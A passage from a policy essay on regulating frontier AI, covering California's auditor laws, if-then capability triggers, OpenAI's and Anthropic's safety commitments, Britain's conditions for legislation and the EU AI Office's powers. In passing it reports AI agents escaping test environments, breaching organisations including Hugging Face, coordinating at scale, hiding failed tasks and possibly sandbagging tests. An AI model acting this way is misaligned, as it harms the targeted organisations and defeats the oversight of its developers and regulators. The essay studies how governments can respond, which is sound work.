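California addressed that problem in September 2026 by passing two laws that regulate auditors but don't require any developer to hire one. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, said in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that industry couldn't be expected to "simply grade its own homework". Sunak had made much the same complaint three years earlier.

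Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) reports that AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law to register with the state from 2029. Auditors can't evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone to an audit who was materially responsible for its subject at the client within the past 12 months. They must keep their reports for at least ten years. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of state-approved "independent verification organizations".

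A developer may still want an audit because, under one of the laws, it can help to reduce legal liability for harm. That gives companies a reason to look for problems, but also to seek a lenient auditor, so the registration rules need to keep lenient auditors out. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued an executive order that moved some deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing the auditing organisations inside frontier companies. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so much of the implementation will depend on his successor.

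### Thresholds that developers choose

All three state laws let developers make the most important decision, which is when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. One company's framework could require them for any model that can complete a simulated network attack, while another's could require them only for a model that succeeds in more than half its attempts. The version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested in April 2026 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. It would have needed the safeguards under the first framework but not the second, and both companies would have complied with the law.

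The penalties may favour vague promises, because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework and is less likely to break one that commits it to little. If a new model crosses a threshold, the developer can also raise the threshold, as long as it publishes a justification.

Supporters of process rules can reply that weak frameworks are useful evidence too. Once every large developer has to publish one, researchers can compare them, customers can ask why one company tests less than its rivals, and legislators can see which promises a later law should make compulsory. This reply is convincing as long as somebody makes these comparisons. It also assumes that danger develops slowly enough for a weak framework to attract criticism before the framework leads to a disaster.

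Published information can also be selective. SB 53 requires summaries of the assessments a developer conducts under its own framework, so a company that leaves a risk out of the framework may never have to publish a test of it. Developers may also redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, security or their own cybersecurity. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer that made such a statement reasonably and in good faith has a defence.

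Outside researchers will see even less of the incident reports, which California exempts from its public records law. Instead, the state will publish anonymised totals each year, starting in 2027. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so officials may have to remove most of the useful detail to avoid identifying a company. Secrecy may be necessary when a report explains how to defeat a safeguard, but it means the evidence will mainly help the officials who receive it.

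### What reporting costs

Writing these documents takes money and expert time, and a company may have to delay a release while its staff finish an assessment. Casper and colleagues respond that documentation generally burdens developers much less than limits on what they can build. They add that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding practices on the list, such as risk assessments and staged releases.

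If the large developers were already doing all this, a law would add little evidence. It would still help by covering companies that do less and by making promises harder to drop quietly. The Californian legislature gave the first reason, finding that not all developers were reporting consistently enough to protect the public. Whether a law makes promises harder to drop depends on enforcement. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company that counts as large, and much less for the biggest, so bad publicity may matter more.

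In the toy calculation, waiting has a total cost of 11 without a reporting rule, and acting now costs 10. A reporting rule that costs 1 and raises the test's detection rate from 60% to 90% lowers the total cost of waiting to 6.6. The rule would offset its own cost if it raised the detection rate by about six percentage points, but it would have to raise it by more than 11 points to make waiting cost less than acting now.

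Nobody can tell from the text of a statute whether a real reporting rule improves detection this much. The first year or two of Californian incident reports should give a rough idea. If the state receives almost none, then serious incidents are rare, the definition is too narrow, or companies aren't reporting them. Audits could help distinguish these explanations by comparing companies' internal records with what they sent to the state.

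### Harm that only deployers see

The state laws place most of their duties on a few rich companies, which is a sensible trade-off. It spares small firms the costs but limits the evidence to what the rich companies can see. The company abroad in Ms Smith's case could publish a framework and file every required report without knowing that an accountancy firm was rejecting good applicants. California's legislature acknowledged a related gap when it found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

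California has begun to regulate deployers separately. According to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026), SB 947 stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, and SB 1119 requires independent child safety audits for operators of companion chatbots. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reports that employers must also give workers written notice when AI causes mass layoffs. Most of these measures protect people directly. The chatbot audits also produce evidence, but regulators learn little about which models make bad decisions from a ban on dismissing workers solely by software.

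Reports from deployers could fill this gap if a regulator combined them. Suppose an employer uses a recruitment tool on 20 men and 20 women a year, and the tool shortlists 10 of the men and 7 of the women. A difference of three could easily be chance. If 100 employers whose tools use the same model report similar figures, the totals are 1,000 of 2,000 men and 700 of 2,000 women, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. Neither a single employer nor the model's developer could have detected this disparity without the combined figures.

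For this to work, each report would have to name the underlying model and its version. The accountancy firm may not know these, so the software company would have to include them in the tool's instructions. The regulator would also need the number of successful applications, since complaints alone can't show whether a tool rejects women more often than men. If the regulator found a pattern, it could ask the software company to investigate the tool. If several tools shared the fault, it could go to the company that trained the model. The EU's incident rules send reports part of the way up the value chain but don't require the software company to pass them to the model's developer.

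Deployers could also supply evidence about frontier risks. A company that gives an agent access to its computers may be the first to notice the agent using a service it wasn't supposed to, or hiding that it failed a task. One such event may look like a software fault, but fifty reports from different customers about the same model would be a good reason to test that model again.

Requiring reports raises considerable practical problems. A small employer may not recognise an incident, and one that does may stay quiet because the report could help Ms Smith to sue. If employers must report every odd result, officials will receive thousands of useless reports. In July 2025, researchers pointed out that there were still no precise standards for who should report harm from AI, what counts as harm and whom to tell. A workable rule could start with high-risk uses and a short standard form, with employers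 giving yearly totals instead of reporting each rejection. It could also bar anyone from treating the report itself as an admission of guilt, while leaving Ms Smith free to use the facts behind it in her claim.

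## From measured risk to binding rule

Many reports about the same model may persuade somebody to test it again, but the test changes nothing unless somebody has to act on the result. A government that postpones limits on frontier models should therefore say which finding would end the delay and what would happen next, because otherwise nobody can distinguish its policy from doing nothing.

### How a trigger works

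A working trigger has four parts: a named capability, a test for it, a person or body that decides what the result means, and a required response. If a law requires "strong safeguards" for any model that can attack a company network but gives nobody the power to interpret test results, a developer whose model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts can deny that the law applies.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, calls such triggers "if-then commitments" in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay release or further development until it does. His main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The commitment is triggered if the model could give a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps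 more than 10%, of making and releasing a weapon that causes catastrophic damage. The person he imagines has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

The developer could then offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting this advice. It would also have to protect the weights well enough that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that couldn't do both shouldn't release the model or even store it. The same trigger could rule out publishing the weights, but Karnofsky leaves that question unresolved because open models also have large benefits.

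The test is harder to design. Ideally, researchers would give novices the model and basic equipment, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment safely, so Karnofsky describes substitutes. Novices could work with a harmless organism that presents similar difficulties. A human expert could stand in for a future model, which would show where people most need help. The cheapest option is a set of written questions, and a model that does badly on them probably can't replace an expert. But frontier models now outscore experts on such questions, so this test can no longer rule out the danger.

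Safeguards also take time to build, so Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer and acting when tests show that a model is getting close. The size of the buffer depends on how fast models improve:

- Warning level = limit ÷ 2^(preparation time ÷ doubling time)

*Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament, reported that the length of the hacking tasks frontier models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Suppose safeguards must be in place by the time models can complete tasks that take an expert 16 hours, and a developer needs ten months to prepare them. At that rate, the developer has to start when models can manage four-hour tasks. If a legislature first needs 20 months to pass a law, it has to start when models can manage only 15-minute tasks, long before most of its members would see a reason to act.

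The calculation assumes steady progress. Narayan added that most of the newest models had exceeded the trend, so the buffer might have to be larger. A legislature can avoid much of the delay by passing the law early and having the limit take effect when the trigger is met.

An if-then commitment can appeal to people who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive, because it requires safeguards only when the capability appears. Someone who thinks it never will has to accept little more than the cost of testing. But Karnofsky concedes that tests can never fully rule out a capability, and that another year or two of experience could make today's triggers look badly chosen. He also thinks the method suits a few large catastrophes better than harm that builds up over many small incidents. Unfair rejections like Ms Smith's build up in this way, and no single capability marks the point where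 a recruitment tool becomes unfair.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies should act on the triggers people might have written in 2020. One such trigger is a model that appears to deceive people or only pretends to share its developers' aims. The post concludes that companies should pause development because models have now done, or nearly done, everything on its list.

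One reply is that anyone writing triggers in 2020 would have been guessing, and that "appears to deceive" could describe an odd answer in a laboratory as well as a concealed attack. These hypothetical triggers also have no test and nobody to apply it. Still, the post is right that waiting is dangerous because people grow used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them. Writing the trigger down beforehand would make that change harder to miss.

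### Principles first, rules later

A trigger covers only the dangers that somebody has foreseen. Legislators can deal with other dangers through broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares such principles with specific rules, such as a duty to follow a particular testing protocol. Rules are easier to enforce than principles and tell developers exactly what to do, but they adapt less well to change and can encourage box-ticking.

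Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with binding principles and a few specific rules where governments can already write them. Regulators and outside bodies would closely supervise how developers comply, while governments urgently built expertise. The law would probably become more specific over time. For example, it might first require developers to protect their model weights adequately. The regulator would then compare developers' security controls, and if one set consistently stopped attackers, it could require all developers to use it.

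This defers less than the British government did in 2024, because the principles would bind developers immediately and only the detailed rules would come later. A company that released an obviously dangerous model could be breaking the law even if no rule mentioned the capability that made it dangerous.

The proposal depends on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if these are wrong. They assume that:

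- People understand frontier risks poorly, and the risks change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to invent better ones.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- Frontier developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

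Regulators' assumed lack of expertise and information is a good reason not to let them write detailed rules, but the plan to defer those rules also relies on them to supervise some of the world's most technically advanced companies. A regulator that can't examine the models would have to accept each developer's own account of what "safe" means. Without a right of access, principles could therefore become little more than voluntary commitments.

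The assumption about uncertainty is reasonable for companies with large legal departments. It fits the software company in Ms Smith's case much less well, because a small firm needs to know which bias test to run and what result is good enough. So a government might sensibly start with principles for frontier developers and specific rules for recruitment tools. The EU's AI Act does something similar, stating the duties of frontier developers broadly and leaving the details to a code of practice.

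Both proposals treat early versions as drafts. Karnofsky argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (December 2024) that early release and repeated improvement may be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough. In the possible timetable from his earlier paper, voluntary commitments would spread for a year or two, formal standards and outside audits would follow, and legislators could perhaps start turning proven commitments into law after about two years. By late 2026, California required large developers to publish their thresholds and follow them, but didn't specify where to set them.

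### What companies did with their own triggers

In a 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky cited two companies with fairly clear commitments. OpenAI's framework allowed it to deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to continue developing one only if that risk was "high" or lower. Anthropic promised to pause deployment and development whenever it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place. OpenAI's commitment faced a serious test in 2026.

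On 5 February, OpenAI treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity at launch for the first time. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* described this as a precaution. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the next level, "Critical". Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* reported that the company also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and OpenAI began releasing the model two days later.

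Because of the rating, the public version refuses advanced requests for help with hacking, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. Under the 2024 wording, though, a risk that stayed critical after safeguards would have stopped further development. OpenAI's safeguards may have reduced the risk of the version it sold, but the company itself set the levels, rated the model and judged the safeguards.

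OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in about seven months. A regulator that started writing rules for the High level in February and needed a year to finish would still have been writing them when OpenAI released a Critical model.

Anthropic changed its commitment before any comparable test took place. A new version of its policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

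Karnofsky had suggested in 2024 that early voluntary commitments could include an "escape clause" of this kind. If a careful company stops and a careless rival continues, the world may get the rival's model first. He wanted companies to include the clause from the start and hoped they wouldn't need it soon. But frontier developers often have a rival close behind, so an exception for companies without a significant lead could apply most of the time.

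A company can drop its promise and still show restraint. Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic held back the full release of a new model because it considered the model too dangerous for the public. But without the promise, customers and governments can't count on the company to do the same next time. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology warned in 2024 that competition to release more capable systems might pull companies away from the public good, and that voluntary commitments would become much harder to manage if more firms built such systems.

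The House of Commons heard similar evidence in 2026. Developers told MPs that they wouldn't release unsafe models, but the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that companies use different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. A shared legal threshold would at least stop a company from gaining an advantage by choosing a weaker one. It wouldn't stop a foreign rival outside the law's reach, which is why Karnofsky expected the method to eventually need international coordination too.

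### Britain's five conditions

In February 2024, the Department also explained what would justify binding measures in the UK. The government would consider them only if all five of these conditions were true:

1. Existing safeguards were no longer adequate.
2. The government had found targeted measures that would reduce the risks.
3. It wasn't confident that every relevant company would carry out voluntary measures effectively.
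4. Existing legal powers couldn't deal with the risks.
5. New duties would significantly reduce risk without unduly harming innovation and competition.

The Department also described a possible law that would apply to the few developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, identified by "dynamic thresholds" based on training compute and capability tests. Developers might have to be open about training data and act against misuse or unfair bias, before or after training. The Department's example of Ms Smith shows why the duty on bias could matter, since it might have applied to the company abroad.

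These conditions are not a trigger in Karnofsky's sense. They specify no capability, test or deadline, and ministers would judge whether safeguards were "adequate". Even if ministers decided all five were met, the government had promised only to consider legislation. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, isn't bound by another government's conditions, but they are a fair standard for judging what happened next.

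Narayan's statement of 7 September described incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself. In one, an agent used a previously unknown software flaw to escape from an isolated test environment. In another, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days. Narayan emphasised that all the incidents arose in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. He said existing best practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them.

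That last point weakens the case for waiting. If the right precautions already existed and expert organisations failed to take them, a government doesn't need more research to make them compulsory. But Narayan listed no bill for frontier developers. He announced £115 million for work on biosecurity and for a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents, and said the government would consider whether its cybersecurity guidance and a planned statutory code should cover autonomous systems in more detail.

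A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. More than 70 MPs and peers went much further, asking Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). It could reasonably reject a ban and still want binding safety rules, but it hadn't proposed those either.

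In October, Narayan told developers not to release systems they couldn't control, and said the government was looking at how organisations should report serious incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out in ITPro that a reporting duty might apply only to victims, such as hospitals and power companies, and not to the companies whose agents had attacked them. The government's later proposal to inspect AI companies was more promising because it would reach the developers.

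On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. The committee's plan would create a way for measured risks to trigger binding action. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would provide the technical evidence, and a separate regulator could delay a release, pause training or suspend a service. The committee noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

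On 30 November, Burnham warned MPs of a "tipping point" and cited a letter from AISI. The letter says that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will work for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. AISI believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham accepted that the existing approach might not always be enough, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI* (2026).

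The letter also raised a problem for anyone designing a trigger. AISI is worried about AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, relaying a Politico report, says signs of this may appear only after it has begun. If so, a government that waits for clear proof will act too late, so the trigger needs to be an earlier sign, such as the share of a company's research that its AI systems do by themselves.

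| Condition from 2024 | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Existing safeguards are inadequate | Agents escaped from test environments, and AISI doubted that current techniques would work for much more capable systems |
| Targeted measures exist | The Commons committee had proposed some, and California had tried others |
| Voluntary measures are unreliable | AISI had lost access to some models for a time, and Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause |
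| Existing powers are insufficient | The government had no statutory right to examine a frontier model before release |
| New duties would do more good than harm | Little direct evidence in either direction |

A minister could reasonably conclude that the first four conditions are met. The fifth is much harder to establish before legislating, because the best evidence about a law's costs comes from companies that have to follow it. California's experience may help, but a government that insisted on strong British evidence could wait indefinitely.

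Downing Street announced a new cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and said he would seek a "Manchester Compact" with the other G20 countries in 2027. The government also promised to pass its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The announcement named no bill on frontier AI safety. By early December 2026, the government had come close to saying that its first condition for such a law was met, but it had not committed to the law.

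### How governments responded to the incidents

Dean Ball had argued in 2024 that governments were unlikely to remain indifferent once AI became visibly dangerous. The events of 2026 in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, offer a partial test:

- 11–13 July: OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They gained access to its production database, according to ITPro.
- 30 July: Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.
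- 9 September: OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Around the same time, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the July attack, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*.
- 29 September: President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.
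- 30 September: An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Reuters reported this in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*.

A supporter of deferral could argue that Ball was right and that the response to the attack was proportionate. Within 12 weeks, a senator was investigating it and the president had persuaded the main developers to accept outside auditors, at least on paper. The known damage was limited, and governments that pass a major law after every alarming incident will probably pass some bad ones.

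On the other reading, governments paid attention, but by early October none of these responses had created a binding federal duty for frontier developers. The FTC's inquiry is weak evidence of a response to the attack, because Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident. The binding American rules came from states that had started work on them before July. The states could make these rules partly because the Senate had rejected a moratorium on state AI laws the year before.

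The federal government's position had barely moved by the end of November. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's warning with Trump's view, posted in September, that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, meanwhile published proposals in November for legislation on risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators and the pace of development.

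Anthropic weakened its own promise to pause and then asked for a law. The game theory of Laufer and colleagues helps explain how both moves can be sincere, because a firm may be willing to spend more on safety only if others have to do the same. Self-interest could also explain them. A large developer may prefer one national law to many state laws, or rules that small rivals can't afford to follow.

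Britain is a second test case because the harm there reached a public service. In late November, a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline. Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools, although investigators hadn't yet identified who they were. He also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that increase could come from organisations looking harder for signs of AI, but the attack on the department was serious regardless of how many others there were.

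The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who thought it took this attack and AISI's letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. Within days, Burnham ordered an investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences. These steps may well make the next attack less damaging, but they mainly address the victims' defences. The government promised only to review whether its cyber bill should cover public services like the one that had just gone offline.

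Ball's prediction about indifference therefore looks better supported than the stronger claim that deferral depends on, that governments will pass and enforce a suitable law in time. A few months is a short time in which to judge any legislature, and several of these governments may still act. But models can improve a great deal in those months. If the length of the hacking tasks they can complete doubles every five months, it grows by more than half between the start of July and the end of September.

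### A limit that waits for its trigger

Parliament or Congress could shorten the delay between measuring a risk and regulating it by passing a limit that takes effect only when a model meets a set condition. Suppose the condition is that a model can take over a simulated company network of a set size and difficulty. A public institute gives the model ten attempts with a fixed computing budget. If it succeeds once, a regulator has 14 days to confirm the result. If the result is confirmed, the developer may offer the model's full hacking abilities only to approved security teams until its safeguards pass a separate test.

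If this law had existed in early 2026 and used the AISI exercise that Claude Mythos Preview completed in April, it would have applied to that model immediately. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview anyway, so the law might have changed little for the company. But the law would also have applied to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had completed the exercise by May, whatever OpenAI's own framework required.

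Several of the objections to early rules apply to this example. The test might not predict attacks on well-defended networks, and a developer could train its model to fail it. The law could let the institute change the test without a new vote and fine companies that hide a capability, but those powers would give officials more discretion and developers less certainty.

For an open-weight model, the regulator would have to run the test before release. This would delay every open-weight release above some threshold, including many harmless ones. A week's delay might be acceptable, but a small developer could struggle if it had to queue for months behind larger companies.

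The law should also specify when a restriction ends. It could require the regulator to repeat the test each year and lift the restriction if defenders had fixed the weaknesses that made the model dangerous. If the regulator missed the deadline, the restriction could lapse unless the regulator published its reasons for a short extension.

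## What each strategy requires of public institutions

The law in that example would need an institute that can run the test and a regulator that can act on the result within 14 days. A value-chain law needs many more offices, because they have to check thousands of products and the organisations that use them, as well as a few large developers.

| What a government needs | Value-chain strategy | Deferral strategy |
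|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | Demand documents, inspect products, order corrections and fine firms at every link | Examine frontier models now, and restrict them once a trigger is met |
| Expert staff | Product inspectors and sector specialists in many offices, with some model experts | One team of model experts, and a few officials who can act on its findings |
| Access to models | Mostly when documents leave a question open | Continuous, including before release and inside the developer's laboratory |
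| Standards | Detailed ones for many kinds of product, ideally before duties begin | Agreed test methods for a few dangerous capabilities |
| Coordination | Between central and national authorities, and between regulators of different sectors | Between testers, ministers, a regulator and institutes abroad |
| Budget | Spread over dozens of authorities | Concentrated in salaries and computing for one institute |
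| Typical failure | Duties start late, or nobody has time to enforce them | Testers lose access, or find a danger that nobody has the power to restrict |

Both kinds of failure happened in 2026. The EU postponed many of its duties for AI products, and the UK's institute temporarily lost access to some of the models it was supposed to test.

### Who would check the recruitment tool

If Ms Smith had applied to a firm in the EU and the high-risk rules were already in force, two authorities would share her case. The AI Office would supervise the company abroad because that company made the model. A national market surveillance authority would supervise the software company and the accountancy firm. Such authorities already remove unsafe toys and appliances from sale.

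The AI Office does supervise some finished products, namely systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). National authorities supervise most others. If the company abroad had sold its own recruitment tool, the AI Office could have examined both the tool and the model. With the software company in between, a national inspector who suspected a problem with the training data would probably have to ask the AI Office for help.

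Member states had to name their authorities by August 2025. A year later, the Commission still said that enforcement depended on countries designating these authorities properly and giving them enough resources. *Article 84* requires the European Commission to designate one or more testing support structures for AI, which could give technical help to an authority without machine-learning engineers.

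*Notified bodies* are independent organisations, often private companies, that a member state has approved to assess products against EU law before they go on sale. A maker of medical software may need one, but the software company in Ms Smith's case assesses its own tool.

Both the notified bodies and the companies that assess themselves need to know what a duty such as "an appropriate level of accuracy" means in practice. The Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to explain this in harmonised standards for high-risk AI. The experts on their standards committees come largely from industry, which brings practical knowledge but also gives companies influence over the rules they will have to follow.

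The standards also affect the notified bodies' workload. A company that makes a biometric identification system can assess it internally if it follows the harmonised standards, but must use a notified body if there are none. Late standards therefore send more products to outside assessors when those assessors have the least guidance.

Authorities also rely on other people to tell them about problems. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three channels that the AI Office has opened:

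- A complaints tool for suspected violations involving AI systems under the AI Office's authority. Complainants have to identify themselves, and the Office can forward a complaint to a national authority.
- An anonymous tool for whistleblowers, such as engineers and contractors who work with a model's developer.
- A channel for companies that build on somebody else's model and think its developer has broken the rules.

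The software company could complain through the channel for downstream companies if the documentation for its model was too thin to use. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that such a complaint imposes no penalty by itself but can give the AI Office the facts it needs to open an inquiry. A small company may still hesitate to complain about a supplier it can't replace.

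### The AI Office's powers over model developers

The law firm WSGR reports that the AI Office calls "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred initial tool and may use its formal powers if the dialogues don't resolve its concerns. The Office has had those powers since 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes them as three steps of increasing severity.

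The Office can start by demanding documents. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a developer must hand over the documentation that the Act already requires and any other information needed to check its compliance. The request has to state its legal basis, purpose, deadline and the possible fines. A developer may answer through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they write.

If the documents aren't enough, the Office can test the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets the Office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the Office. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code, through an online interface or other technical means.

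Finally, the European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request that the developer take steps to comply with the documentation duties, add safeguards against a systemic risk, or restrict the model's sale. In the most serious cases, it can request that the developer withdraw or recall the model. The developer can also offer commitments during talks, and the Commission can make these binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour.

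Suppose the Office suspects that a model can take over company networks. It could ask for the developer's test results and, if they omit the newest version, appoint experts to repeat the test on that version. If the new results raised serious and substantiated concern, the Commission could require better safeguards.

The AI Office could act on a trigger of the kind described earlier, but Articles 91 to 93 don't contain one. They specify no capability, test or limit, and the Commission may act "where necessary and appropriate". This flexibility is useful for dangers nobody foresaw, but it also means the Commission can lawfully take no action after receiving an alarming result.

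Article 93 also requires an evaluation before the Commission can seek new safeguards, so an office that can't carry out evaluations can't use that power. The article doesn't require one before the Commission restricts or recalls a model. But a developer would almost certainly challenge a recall in court, and the Commission would struggle to defend it without test results.

According to Mondaq, the AI Office can inspect a company's premises and interview people there when examining the finished products it supervises, but the three articles on models give it no comparable right to enter a laboratory. An inspector could therefore visit a developer to examine its chatbot, but would have to rely on requests for information and access when examining the underlying model.

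### How large the fines can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines for model developers at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million. The same cap applies whether a developer breaks its duties, ignores a request for information, gives misleading answers, refuses access to a model or fails to carry out a requested measure.

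Christoph gives a lower maximum fine of 1% or €7.5 million for developers that refuse information or access, but Article 101 sets no lower maximum for refusal. Mondaq places that figure in Article 99(5), which covers incorrect, incomplete or misleading information that companies give to notified bodies or national authorities about AI systems. If the fine for refusing access were only a third of the fine for the violation itself, a developer with something to hide might find it cheaper to refuse.

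Before fining a developer, the Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings and let it respond. The Commission must also consider commitments under the code of practice. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Christoph puts the maximum fine for a company the size of Alphabet, Google's parent, at more than €9 billion, compared with the $1 million that California can impose for a violation of its frontier law.

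Large fines may be rare at first. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than major fines in the first year. He thinks companies should worry more about having to stop using a system until they can prove it complies. Early enforcement of the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, gives some support to this prediction. Christoph notes that the Commission opened several cases against large platforms within months of that law taking effect but imposed no fines in them during the first year.

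### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model developers in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published proper summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks.

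Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". For finished AI systems, companies don't have to answer a "simple" request, although they can be fined for a misleading reply. For models, Article 91 makes no such distinction, and the developer must answer.

The Commission then contacted OpenAI and Anthropic in October about AI agents that had broken into other companies' systems during tests, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. On 6 November it sent both companies further questions. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which took place in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had since changed.

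Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had filed incident reports but that these didn't give her a full picture. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. Developers can't report incidents they don't know about, so a duty to report has to come with a duty to monitor agents closely enough to notice them.

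On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Any such case would face a legal difficulty. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), relaying a *New York Times* report on the Hugging Face attack, notes that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) describe doubts about whether the law covers models that escape from a test. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could still show a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The exemption would also be harder to claim for a model that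 was already on sale when its developer ran the test.

The exemption is reasonable for a university experiment or a small prototype, but it is poorly suited to frontier models, which can cause harm outside the laboratory before anyone sells them. If the courts read it broadly, the EU would have strong powers over released models but weak powers over the incidents that most alarmed governments in 2026. California's law at least requires large developers to address risks from models they use only internally.

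### Staffing the AI Office

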